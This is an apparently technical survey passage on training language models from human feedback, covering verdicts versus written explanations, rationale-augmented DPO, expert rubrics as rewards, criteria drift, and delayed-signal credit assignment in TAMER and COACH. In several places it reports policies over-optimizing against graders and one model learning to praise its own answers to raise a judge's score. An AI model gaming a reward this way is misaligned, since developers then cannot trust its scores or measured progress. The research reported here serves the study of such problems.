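Suppose two answers about refunds differ in the time limit they state, in length and in tone. The rater picks the 14-day answer and says the limit decided it. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, infer from such a remark that the features the rater left out did not matter for this choice. Developers can then swap the length or the tone between the two answers, keep the rater's choice, and train on the new pairs too. Two unmentioned features give three extra comparisons, because developers can swap either one or both. If there are six features and the rater names one, swaps give up to 31 extra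 comparisons.

Peng and colleagues tested this with imaginary mushrooms that had six features, such as color and smell, whose values add up to a total reward. They asked for choices between whole mushrooms and also for preferences about single features ("which color is better?"), and gave the two equal weight in the loss. Reward models trained on both kinds of preference became accurate after fewer comparisons than models trained only on choices between whole mushrooms. The advantage was greatest when only one of the six features affected the reward. This held for simulated raters and in a study with 36 people.

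In the same study, raters who described the important features did not take significantly longer than raters who only chose, but raters who compared the mushrooms on every feature did. With 12 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate difference in time. The task was also unusually easy, because the researchers had given participants the scoring rule and they only had to report it, whereas a rater of real answers has to work out what mattered. Text is also harder to separate into features, and Peng and colleagues mention toxicity as one that developers can't easily swap between two texts.

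### Training on the choice and the reason together

DPO can take in a reason through an extra term in its loss. Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, minimize

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right) - \gamma \log \pi(e \mid x, y_w \succ y_l)$$

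The first term is ordinary DPO. In the second, $e$ is a written reason for preferring $y_w$ to $y_l$, and the policy learns to produce it given the prompt, both answers and the choice. The constant $\gamma$ sets the weight of the second term. At test time the policy only answers the prompt, so any benefit must come from what it learned by explaining the choices.

On the Orca dataset, ordinary DPO needed about 9,000 comparisons to beat the starting model in 60% of cases. When the comparisons came with reasons, 3,000 were enough, and more data raised the win rate above 66%, which DPO alone did not reach. The answers also became shorter, averaging 364 units of length instead of 2,021, because conciseness was a common reason for preferring an answer. A language model wrote all the reasons, and GPT-4o judged the results.

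Just and colleagues then shuffled the reasons so that each comparison came with a reason written for another. The resulting model won less than 1% of head-to-head comparisons against the model trained on the original reasons. When they instead reversed the meaning of each reason, the model won 10%. A bad explanation can therefore harm the model as well as waste a rater's time. General reasons such as "clearer and more direct" also worked faster than detailed ones that cited particular passages, probably because the same general reason applies to many comparisons. But in the refund example, a general reason such as "more accurate" doesn't tell anyone that the limit is 14 days.

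### Reasons written by people

Reasons from human raters have a more mixed record. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, collected about 7,000 comparisons in which annotators, usually three to five per comparison, each chose an answer and wrote down why. They trained versions of Llama 3.1 70B as reward models and tested them on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model picks the better of two answers. The model trained to write the human reason before choosing scored 88.1. The same model trained to output only the choice scored 90.0, and Bradley-Terry models scored between 91.5 and 94.1. Training on reasons did most of its harm in mathematics and coding, where the score fell from 90.9 to 84.9. On difficult chat comparisons, it raised the score slightly, from 80.0 to 82.2.

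A model trained to reproduce a rater's reason word for word also learns the rater's phrasing, as it does when trained to imitate a full rewrite. Later work lets the reward model write a reason in its own words and checks it against the human's.

Such checks are useful because a reward model can make the right choice for a bad reason. With only two answers to choose from, a random guess is right half the time. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several AI models' critiques with human critiques of the same answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a flawed critique in 26% of the comparisons it judged correctly, and a small model specially trained to judge answers did so in 44% of its correct comparisons. Training on verdicts alone reinforces these lucky guesses.

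The remedy was to give the reward model a bonus when it chose correctly and its critique made the same main points as the human critique. For data without human critiques, a second model predicted the bonus. The bonus raised the average accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter reward model across seven benchmarks from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper gives the second average as 64.8%, but its seven scores average 63.4%.) AI judges compared a policy trained with this reward model against one trained with the verdict-only version, and the first won 52% of comparisons and lost 39%.

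A successor gets more out of each critique by keeping its separate points. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, train one model to list the points that a good critique of two answers should cover, using lists that a large AI model extracted from human critiques. Another model marks each point as covered, missing or wrong in the reward model's critique. If $m$ points are covered, $u$ missing and $e$ wrong, the critique scores

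$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

For example, a critique of the refund answer should cover three points: the receipt, the card and the limit. A critique that gets the first two right scores 0.8 if it doesn't mention the limit and 0.67 if it wrongly confirms the limit as 30 days. The reward model earns this score only when it also chooses the answer people preferred. If all its attempts choose wrongly, it gets one attempt back with the marked list of points and tries again, without being told which answer was preferred.

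Li and colleagues trained reward models on 60,000 comparisons, 12,000 of which had human critiques. The table shows average accuracy on seven benchmarks for reward models built from two base models.

| What the training used | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| Verdicts, with critiques reduced to one similarity score | 66.3 | 67.2 |
| Verdicts, with critiques turned into lists of points | 69.2 | 70.3 |

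The similarity bonus, which had helped in the earlier paper, made almost no difference in this rerun. The lists of points raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points, even though four-fifths of the comparisons had no human critique. A policy trained with the Gemma-based reward model also benefited. It followed precise instructions 87.1% of the time, compared with 84.8% before training and 83.7% after training with the verdict-only reward model. Human explanations can help, but in these experiments the gain depended on preserving their content.

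### Reasons that raters make up afterwards

People often can't say what made them choose. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 online workers to choose between pairs of AI answers and then justify each choice while seeing only the chosen answer. In 200 cases, Wu secretly showed them the rejected answer instead. The workers noticed 9% of these swaps. One worker had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the other answer, which described Lucifer as a planet, the worker praised it as specific and accurate.

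Of the 200 justifications, 21% relied on content from the answer the person had rejected. Another 34.5% matched the original choice even though the writer had not reported the swap, and 35.5% were too vague to match either answer. AI models did most of this sorting, with manual checks. People who missed the swap wrote justifications as long as genuine ones and spent as long writing them, so a developer couldn't filter these out by length or writing time.

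Real rating tools don't swap answers, and many keep both on the screen, so the 91% failure rate doesn't carry over directly. But the experiment does show that a fluent reason is poor evidence of what caused a choice. That may matter less for training than it seems, because a reason only needs to be true of the answers. The language model in Just and colleagues' experiment wrote its reasons after the fact, for choices it had not made, and they still helped. Anyone can check a comment like "it says 30 days, but the policy page says 14", whatever the rater was thinking, but not a comment that one answer feels more trustworthy.

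In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that verdicts often reflect preferences that raters construct on the spot. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from their data, the majority judgment about whether a response was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

There is little evidence that writing a reason makes raters choose more carefully. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) reports that the share of unanimous judgments about correctness rose from 0.61 to 0.75 after raters were told to concentrate on major errors and omissions, but these raters didn't have to write anything down. Annotators for *HelpSteer2-Preference* had to justify every choice, and their raw agreement was only moderate, at 0.489 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Neither project compared raters who had to give reasons with similar raters who only had to choose.

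### An expert who can grade only a few outputs

Explanations have their best results where good judges are scarce. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, studied the case in which an expert can judge any single output well but can't keep up with the number that reinforcement learning produces. They used two tasks without checkable answers:

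- Qwen3-8B wrote short stories of about 1,000 words, with Claude Opus 4.1 in the role of the expert.
- Claude Haiku 4.5 read a proposal for a research project in AI alignment and planned the best first experiment in about 1,000 words. Claude Opus 4.5 played the expert.

The expert wrote a long critique of each output it graded, considered what score the output deserved, and gave a number from 0 to 100. A weaker grader, built from the same model as the policy, scored all the other outputs during training. Ye and Benton wanted to know how best to pass the expert's judgment on to this grader.

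To set a ceiling, they first trained each policy on the expert's own score for every output, which took on the order of 100,000 gradings. This raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. They then measured every other method by the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{score after the method} - \text{score before training}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{score before training}}$$

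A method that improves the stories by 31 points therefore recovers about 80% of the gap. When the weaker grader used the expert's grading instructions without the expert's feedback, training recovered 8% of the gap for stories and 39% for plans before over-optimization began.

#### Feedback in the grader's prompt

The first group of methods left the grader's parameters alone and put the expert's feedback in its prompt, mostly as a rubric, a written list of criteria. Training went in rounds:

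1. The policy writes fresh outputs and the expert grades them.
2. The expert model turns ten of these gradings into a rubric. It writes 20 versions for stories or 10 for plans, and the researchers keep the three that best reproduce the expert's preferences among several answers to the same prompt.
3. The policy trains for 50 steps on the grader's scores.
4. The expert grades 100 new outputs. If its average score has held up, step 3 repeats. If the score has fallen by a standard deviation or more, the policy is over-optimizing, so training stops and a new round begins with fresh feedback.

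For stories, this recovered up to 35% of the gap with about 3,000 gradings, a fiftieth of the number the ceiling required. Nearly all the improvement came before the second or third rubric. For plans, the rubrics also recovered about 35%, slightly less than the plain instructions alone. The rubric apparently contained little that was new to the stronger grader. Each rubric was based on only ten gradings, and the expert spent most of their time comparing rubrics and checking for over-optimization. Choosing outputs that the grader scored inconsistently, or differently from the expert, produced no better prompts than choosing at random.

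#### Feedback in the grader's parameters

In the second group of methods, Ye and Benton fine-tuned the grader on the expert's feedback. They began with a large batch of gradings of the untrained policy's outputs, because a small batch reduced the grader's agreement with the expert. They then collected new gradings at fixed intervals (every 500 or 800 steps for stories and every 250 for plans) rather than waiting for signs of over-optimization.

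| What the grader learned from | Gradings at the start + in each later round | Gap recovered, stories | Gap recovered, plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full grading text, largest budget | 20,000 + 10,000 (plans: 6,000 + 3,000) | 100% | 100% |
| Full grading text, smaller budget | 9,000 + 4,500 (plans: 3,000 + 1,500) | about 80% | 100% |
| Full grading text, smallest budget | 3,000 + 1,500 | about 80% | – |
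| Comments without scores | 3,000 + 1,500 | about 80% | – |
| Scores without comments | 20,000 + 10,000 | over-optimized within 200 steps in every round | – |

In the comments-only version, the grader received the expert's comment in its prompt and wrote its own grading. Fine-tuning then trained it to produce that grading without the comment, a method closely related to self-distillation. This worked as well as training the grader to copy the expert's full text with the same amount of data, so the expert's scores added little once the grader had the comments.

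The scores-only grader did badly despite having the largest budget. Each new batch restored its agreement with the expert, but each time the policy found new ways to exploit it within 200 steps. However, this grader produced a number directly, while the others wrote a critique before scoring, which may explain some of their robustness. An experiment with a grader that writes critiques but learns only from scores would separate the effect of writing a critique from the effect of the feedback used in training.

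Collecting feedback in rounds also improved the grader. Ye and Benton retrained the story policy from scratch with graders saved from different rounds. The second- and third-round graders recovered the whole gap, but the first-round grader, which had seen only the untrained policy's stories, did not.

In these experiments, an AI expert supplied the feedback, set the ceiling and judged the results. Human experts get tired, contradict one another and write less. The experiments covered only two tasks, with one or two training runs per method, and runs on identical data sometimes differed noticeably. The scores-only grader failed too consistently to be explained by chance, but the difference between 80% and 100% is less certain, since Ye and Benton attribute it mainly to unstable training.

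### What 100 hours of rating buys

With the times assumed for the refund answers, reviewers can spend 100 hours giving 6,000 verdicts at one minute each or writing 1,000 explanations at six minutes each. An explanation must therefore be at least as useful for training as six verdicts to be worth the extra time.

Ye and Benton report needing 3 to 50 times fewer gradings, but this doesn't show whether an explanation is worth more than a verdict. They compare feedback passed on through a grader with an expert who scores every output directly. A developer who collects verdicts would train a reward model on them and avoid most of that scoring too. The scores-only grader comes closer to the right comparison, because it received almost seven times as many gradings as the comments-only one and still did worse. But its scores came from an expert who had written a full critique first, so they took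 as much expert time as the comments and were probably better than one-minute verdicts.

In Just and colleagues' results, 3,000 comparisons with reasons matched 9,000 without, a ratio of about three. If people wrote equally useful reasons at six minutes each, 1,000 of them would help as much as 3,000 verdicts, but the same money would buy 6,000 verdicts. The ratio changes once more verdicts stop helping. Ordinary DPO leveled off at about 60%, and a developer at that point can't get the remaining improvement by buying more verdicts.

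An explanation doesn't always take six times as long as a verdict. Most of the work in judging a long output is reading it, which the rater has to do either way. If an expert needs 20 minutes to read and judge an experiment plan and 10 more to explain the judgment, 100 hours is enough for 300 verdicts or 200 explanations. An explanation then only has to be one and a half times as useful as a verdict to justify the extra time.

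A developer can also ask for reasons on only some comparisons. With one explanation for every five comparisons, as in *EnGRICH*, the 100 hours would cover 3,000 refund comparisons, 600 of them explained. Li and colleagues' 3-point gain doesn't show that this is better than 6,000 plain verdicts, because their verdict-only model had the same number of comparisons, not hours. A mixture also needs care in training. When Wang, Wang and colleagues gave the critique bonus only on comparisons with human critiques and trained on plain verdicts for the rest, the reward model did worse than with verdicts alone.

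### Which to ask for

Verdicts are better value than explanations for short outputs that many people can judge quickly, especially if the qualities that matter vary independently. A shop with thousands of customers can learn from their clicks that they dislike long replies, because some long replies are accurate and some are not, which lets the shop separate the effect of length from that of accuracy. Verdicts also suit matters of taste, where raters know what they like but may invent the reason. If the training software can use only a preferred and a rejected answer, or reduces each critique to one number, there is little point in paying for the critique.

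An explanation is worth more than a verdict when two qualities nearly always occur together. If every answer with the right refund limit is also the shorter one, even 6,000 verdicts can't show whether raters care about the limit or the length, but one rater can say which in a sentence. Explanations are also worth more when experts are few, when reading takes most of their time, or when the AI model will be trained long enough to exploit a reward model trained only on scores. The rater must be able to point to something others can check, such as the line on the refund policy page, and the developers need a way to discard reasons that fail the check.

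## Writing the criteria before the outputs exist

An expert on the shop's refund policy could write a rubric for questions about returns before the model has answered any. The rubric might require, for example, that an answer give the 14-day limit and mention the receipt. A second AI model, the judge, then checks each answer against the rubric, and the result replaces the reward model's score. The expert writes the criteria only once because the judge can reuse them throughout training. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports a training run in which a judge scored about 12,800 answers (50 steps, each with 32 prompts and eight answers per prompt) for roughly $12.

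A rubric gives reasons, as an explanation does, but the expert has to think of them before seeing any mistakes. Ye and Benton's rubrics were easier to write in this respect, because their expert model had already graded some outputs.

### Scoring two answers

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turn the judge's verdicts into a reward with a weighted sum:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

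Here $c_j$ is 1 if answer $y$ to prompt $x$ meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. Suppose the shop's expert writes four criteria, and the model produces the familiar 30-day answer and a 14-day answer that doesn't mention the card.

| Criterion | Weight | 30-day answer | 14-day answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the refund limit as 14 days | 5 | no | yes |
| Tells the customer to keep the receipt | 2 | yes | yes |
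| Says the money goes back to the card used | 2 | yes | no |
| Has no more than three sentences | 1 | yes | yes |
| **Reward** | | **0.5** | **0.8** |

Both answers would meet three of the four criteria, so with equal weights each would score 0.75, and training would not favor the correct one.

Criteria can also have negative weights, in which case the total is usually divided by the sum of the positive weights only. If the expert adds "gives a limit other than 14 days" with a weight of −5, the 30-day answer drops to 0 and the 14-day answer stays at 0.8. An answer that gives no limit fails the first criterion but avoids the penalty, so a wrong number now scores lower than a missing one.

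### Who writes the criteria

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the largest public sets of expert criteria. For 1,100 tasks in law and finance, 182 professionals wrote 19,356 criteria, 10 to 30 per task, with weights from −10 to +10. Each criterion had to test one thing, have a yes-or-no answer and contain all the information needed to apply it. "Gives the correct refund limit" would fail the last rule, because the judge would have to know the limit already. HealthBench, which 262 physicians worked on, is larger, with 48,562 criteria for 5,000 health conversations.

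When Akyürek and colleagues asked independent experts whether each criterion was valid, agreement was 93.9%. This doesn't show that two experts would write similar rubrics, because accepting someone else's criterion is easier than arriving at the same one independently. Experts agreed much less about whether a given answer met the criteria. On 101 tasks, two experts who graded the same answers reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.589, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two of the three AI judges tested agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other.

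Models write most of the rubrics used for training. In the main experiments of Gunjal and colleagues, GPT-4o and o3-mini wrote the criteria for about 40,000 questions in medicine and science, using reference answers that came with the questions. Training Qwen2.5-7B on these rubrics with GRPO raised its HealthBench score by up to 31% relative to training on a judge's plain score from 1 to 10. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as "the response is concise", did worse than criteria written for each prompt because it missed what the particular question required.

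A smaller experiment compared authors. The policy trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts, and the test used 1,000 others.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's score from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| The same, with a reference answer to compare against | 31.7% |
| AI-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| AI-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |

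Showing the judge a reference answer gave most of the improvement even without a rubric. Among the rubrics, access to a reference answer mattered more than whether a person or a model wrote the criteria.

Judge models also agreed with people more often when their rubrics were based on reference answers. Gunjal and colleagues took about 3,000 answers that medical practitioners had approved and made an altered copy of each. Judge models of every size picked the approved answer more often with a rubric than without one, and more often still when the rubric's author had seen a reference answer. This narrow test measures whether a judge notices deliberate changes, and people's choices between two ordinary answers may be harder to match.

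Human-written rubrics did better in a later comparison. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) trained the instruction-tuned version of the same model on either human-written rubrics or rubrics written by o3-mini. Training on the human rubrics gave better results on seven of nine measures, including AlpacaEval, where the win rate was 46.4%, compared with 39.5% for the o3-mini rubrics.

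A model that writes criteria from memory tends to write superficial ones. If it hasn't seen the shop's policy page, it might write "states a clear time limit", and the 30-day answer would pass. *RubricArmor* (2026) gives examples of vague criteria that let wrong answers through and of rubrics that leave out an essential criterion. Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, have a model search for facts and common mistakes over several rounds before it writes any criteria. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 1,000 prompts using rubrics that GPT-5 wrote this way, and it beat the best comparable model by 3.8 points on ResearchQA, a test of research questions. The competing models also differed in training data and methods, so the gain can't all be attributed to the search.

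### What a model learns from a rubric

*Autorubric* used 402 prompts with complicated instructions, each with about seven criteria that experts had checked. A small Qwen model trained on four-fifths of the prompts, with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. Its average score on the training prompts rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then fell during the last two. More training on a fixed rubric can therefore undo some of the progress, though this isn't over-optimization in the usual sense, because the score itself got worse.

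On the 81 prompts kept out of training, the score rose from 0.756 to 0.795 at the best checkpoint, and the number of perfect answers from 21 to 30. Rao and Callison-Burch chose that checkpoint using the same 81 prompts, so the gain looks larger than it would on new prompts. When GPT-5.4-mini judged new answers from the two models, the gain shrank to 0.023, which could be due to chance.

The model improved most on criteria about style, phrasing and format, and continued to fail some about content and facts. The grouping was rough, based on keywords, but the pattern is plausible. A model can learn to write three sentences by trying different lengths, but it can learn the refund limit that way only if it sometimes guesses 14, because a criterion that every attempt fails provides no training signal. In the refund rubric, a model that never guesses 14 could earn the five points for the receipt,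 the card and the length, and stay at a score of 0.5.

The judge can also ignore a criterion's meaning. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this on 1,000 HealthBench conversations by reversing the meaning of the criteria and leaving the answers unchanged. A careful judge should then reverse its verdict every time, but Gemma did so in only 16.8% of cases and LLaMA in 32.2%. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, and some may have been faulty despite a manual check, but that could hardly explain failure rates this high. Judges like these seem to react largely to their general impression of an answer. The better results in *PRBench* came from stronger judges, so a developer should compare the judge with an expert on a few hundred verdicts before training on its scores.

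### Should the points simply be added up?

A plain sum ignores how much each verdict reveals about an answer. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) object in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* that an expert's points state how much a criterion should count, not how much its verdict reveals. If all eight sampled answers mention the receipt, that criterion adds the same amount to each score and doesn't separate them. In their experiments, between 52% and 81% of criteria had the same verdict for every answer in a group. Very different answers can also get the same total. A rambling reply that gives the 14-day limit but fails the rubric's other three criteria scores 0.5, the same as the 30-day answer.

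Item response theory is a method for scoring tests whose questions differ in difficulty. Yazdani and colleagues treat each criterion as a test question and each answer as a student with an unknown quality $z$. The probability that the answer meets criterion $j$ is

$$P_j(z) = \Phi\big(a_j (z - b_j)\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The difficulty $b_j$ is the quality at which an answer has an even chance of passing. The discrimination $a_j$ determines how steeply the chance rises around that point. The reward is the value of $z$ that best explains the whole pattern of passes and fails, given a starting assumption that most answers are near the middle of the scale. A small network predicts $a_j$ and $b_j$ from the text of the prompt and the criterion, and updates its predictions as new verdicts come in.

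Qwen3.5-4B met 1.7 percentage points more criteria when trained with this method than with the weighted sum, on average over four datasets. The gains were largest on difficult criteria, at 2.8 to 5.6 points in medicine and science. On two other models, the two methods performed about equally. Each condition had only one training run, so the evidence for better answers is modest. The method may matter more in practice for reducing the judge's work. It can predict which criteria will be informative, so the judge could skip half of them, and the trained model still scored within 0.1 points of one trained on the full weighted sum.

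The estimated quality doesn't use the expert's weights, so it can be badly wrong. Suppose the refund limit has a difficulty of 1, the other three criteria have a difficulty of −1, and all four discriminate equally. With a standard normal prior, the estimated quality is 0.24 for the 30-day answer and 0.17 for the 14-day answer. The answer with the wrong limit scores higher because failing an easy criterion lowers the estimate more than failing a hard one. A higher discrimination for the refund limit could reverse the order, but the method estimates discrimination from patterns in the verdicts, not from how much a mistake harms the customer.

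Yazdani and colleagues restrict their method to rubrics whose criteria all reflect one shared quality. Ignoring the weights did no visible harm in their data, where the score weighted by the assigned points also rose by 1.7. Gunjal and colleagues found that removing the importance labels from their AI-written rubrics didn't hurt results either (38.8% without them, 37.2% with them). The weighted sum is still safer when one criterion matters far more than the rest, as the refund limit does.

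### People find their criteria by grading

The main argument against writing criteria first is that people don't fully know them yet. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine professionals who build software on language models. The participants had to set up automatic checks for a model that picked out well-known people and organizations from tweets. They edited criteria suggested by GPT-4, then marked outputs good or bad.

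Grading outputs led participants to keep changing their criteria, an effect that Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Five participants wanted to add criteria when they met a new kind of mistake, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them first rejected any output that contained something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they required only that most items be proper nouns. Another became unsure what their rule about hashtags meant after noticing that some outputs turned "#Nike" into "Nike". "I think it's hard to know until you see it," this participant said. Grading a few outputs before choosing any criteria helped, but participants who did so still revised their criteria later.

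This was a small study with sessions of about an hour, and most participants worked on a task they were given. People might settle on stable criteria for a job they know well, but Shankar and colleagues doubt it because the changes in criteria depended on what the model produced. They point out that teachers also revise their grading rubrics as they read more students' work.

People who change their criteria after seeing an unforeseen mistake have learned something about what they want. But if they relax "all" to "most" after reading many flawed outputs, they may only be getting used to the flaws. If the shop's model never mentions the card, the expert could come to feel that the card doesn't matter, even though customers would still want to know where their money went.

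*Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) builds on this work with a tool that derives criteria from scored outputs instead of requiring them in advance. It looks for what outputs with the same score have in common and how they differ from outputs with other scores.

### Revising the rubric after each batch

Developers can respond to criteria drift by treating the first rubric as a draft. They train for a while, look at the new outputs, add or change criteria, and continue training. These revisions are necessary because training changes what the model produces. Once every answer gives the 14-day limit, the largest item in the refund rubric no longer separates good answers from bad ones. The model may also learn tricks that the rubric's author didn't anticipate. Rezaei and colleagues cite a case in which the judge gave higher scores to a model that had begun to praise its own answers with phrases like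 "the following advice is the most relevant".

Human revision is practical for one kind of question but takes very long for many. If the shop's expert reads 20 new answers after each of ten batches, at two minutes per answer, the work takes just under seven hours. The same routine would take more than 7,000 hours for 1,100 tasks that each have their own rubric, as in *PRBench*.

Rezaei and colleagues therefore leave the revision to a model:

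1. At each training step, the current policy and an earlier version each write eight answers to the same prompt.
2. o3-mini compares the answers in pairs, lists differences that the existing rubric doesn't cover, and turns the useful ones into new criteria with weights.
3. It merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.
4. The judge scores the answers on the human-written criteria and the new ones together.

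One of their examples is a question about how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric only requires the answer to mention limewater turning milky. Two answers pass, but one adds the useful point that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, while the other adds an irrelevant remark about solubility. The rubric gives both the same score, but comparing them shows what it is missing.

The added criteria raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 46.4% to 55.0%. With a correction for answer length, the rate rose only from 28.0% to 30.4%, so longer answers probably account for much of the gain. Having o3-mini write new criteria from single answers, rather than comparing answers in pairs, reached only 48.1% without the length correction. Because no person took part in these revisions, they can catch differences that a model rates as important, but they can't reveal that the shop's expert has changed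 their mind.

The method needs eight extra comparisons for every prompt at every step, and it gives the judge more to check. The human-written rubrics for everyday prompts averaged about ten criteria, so eight more add nearly 80% to the judging. Letting the rubric and the policy change together is also risky. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, warn of feedback loops in which the criteria drift along with the model they are supposed to correct.

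Revising a rubric also makes scores from before and after the change impossible to compare. The same 30-day answer scored 0.5 under the first refund rubric and 0 once the penalty for a wrong limit was added. To find out whether the model is improving, developers have to rescore old outputs with the new rubric or keep a separate, fixed rubric that isn't used in training. Rezaei and colleagues took the second approach, using fixed, human-written criteria for science and mathematics questions. The model trained with revisions scored 41.5%, compared with 39.2% for the one trained without them.

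## Matching feedback to the part of the output it concerns

The 30-day refund answer scored 0.5 on the shop's first rubric, and training usually applies that score to the answer's correct sentences as well as to the wrong limit. Researchers studied this problem, called credit assignment, before RLHF for language models existed, in experiments where a person watches an agent act and presses a button to approve or disapprove. Credit assignment is difficult in those experiments because people press the button late.

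### Spreading a late signal over recent actions

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). A trainer presses one key for good behavior and another for bad. The agent learns a model that predicts the trainer's signal for each possible action, then takes the action with the highest predicted signal.

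In Tetris, the agent placed less than one piece per second, so trainers could respond to each placement before the next. In Mountain Car, where a simulated car has to rock back and forth between two hills to gain speed, the agent acted about every 0.15 seconds. People usually react 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they are responding to, so the car has taken between one and five more actions by the time a trainer's signal arrives.

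TAMER deals with this by dividing each signal among the recent actions. It starts from an assumed probability density $f$ for the trainer's delay. If an action lasted from $t_s$ to $t_e$ and the signal arrives at $t_f$, the action's credit is the probability that the signal was meant for it:

$$c = \int_{t_f - t_e}^{t_f - t_s} f(t)\,dt$$

Suppose the agent acts every 0.3 seconds, the trainer's signal arrives at 3.0 seconds, and every delay between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds is equally likely. The trainer must then be reacting to something in the 0.6-second window between 2.2 and 2.8 seconds.

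| Action | Overlap with the window | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 to 2.4 s | 0.2 s | 1/3 |
| 2.4 to 2.7 s | 0.3 s | 1/2 |
| 2.7 to 3.0 s | 0.1 s | 1/6 |

Earlier actions get no credit. TAMER averages its predictions for the three actions that do get credit, weighted by their credit, and adjusts the predictions to bring that average closer to the trainer's signal. Some credit always goes to actions the trainer wasn't judging. These errors partly cancel over many signals because the neighboring actions vary from one signal to the next.

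Knox and Stone argue that a short window is enough because an attentive trainer already considers an action's long-term effects when judging it. An agent that learns from a game's score has a harder task, since it may have to trace a point back through its entire history of actions.

*Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaces the simple prediction model with a neural network and uses the credits differently. Suppose the signal is +1 and the predictions for the three actions are 0.4, 1.6 and 0.4. Their weighted average is 1, so the original TAMER does not change them. Deep TAMER compares each prediction with the signal separately and moves all three toward 1, the middle one most.

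Nine people used Deep TAMER to train agents to play the Atari game Bowling. After 15 minutes and about 1,000 signals each, six of the nine had an agent that bowled better than they did. Trainers tended to wait until they saw how many pins fell, so their signals came 2 to 4 seconds after the throw. Warnell and colleagues used a delay curve in which all delays up to 4 seconds were equally likely, which put more than half of the credit on delays over 2 seconds. A second group of eight trainers used a curve from the original TAMER work, which has an average delay of 0.56 seconds and puts less than 1% of the credit on delays over 2 seconds. Their agents did worse. A delay curve therefore has to allow for what trainers wait to see as well as their reaction time. Poole and Lee (2021) note in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* that researchers have hardly explored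 which curve is best.

### A fixed delay and a fading trace

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, use a different method, called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). It assumes one fixed delay of $d$ steps and keeps a fading record of what the agent did before that. It has no model of the trainer and changes the policy directly. At every step it computes

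$$e \leftarrow \lambda e + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{t-d} \mid s_{t-d}), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha f e$$

The gradient in the first formula is the direction of change in the policy's parameters $\theta$ that makes the action from $d$ steps ago more probable. The eligibility trace $e$ adds up these directions, and the factor $\lambda$, which is below 1, shrinks the older ones at every step. When feedback $f$ arrives, the second formula moves the parameters along the trace at a learning rate $\alpha$. Praise makes the recent actions in the trace more probable and criticism makes them less probable, with the strongest effect on the latest action. If the trainer gives no feedback, $f$ is zero and the policy doesn't change.

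MacGlashan and colleagues tried COACH on a wheeled robot that chose an action every 0.033 seconds, and set the delay to six steps, about 0.2 seconds. For ordinary signals $\lambda$ was 0.95, so an action's share of the credit halved about every 0.45 seconds. For a special strong reward it was 0.9999, so the halving time was almost four minutes. The trainer gave the strong reward after using a ball to lure the robot to a cylinder, to reinforce the whole approach at once. The robot learned all five behaviors, each in under two minutes. With TAMER, which divided each signal among actions less than a second old, it didn't learn the lure task. But the trainer was one of the researchers and knew how the algorithm worked.

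The right delay also depends on the task. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), Arumugam, Lee and colleagues applied COACH to Minecraft, where a delay of one step, just over a second, worked.

A signal can also mislead even when the algorithm has matched it to the right action. In another experiment by MacGlashan and colleagues, online workers trained a virtual dog to reach a goal, rating each step from −50 to 50. In the last round, all the workers saw the same first step. Workers whose dog had behaved badly until then gave the step 9.8 on average, while those whose dog had taken the same mediocre route all along gave it −18.3. They were judging the step against what they had come to expect. TAMER treats the signal as a fixed value for the action, whereas COACH treats it as a judgment of whether the action was better or worse than the agent's current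 behavior.

### What happens when an algorithm ignores the delay

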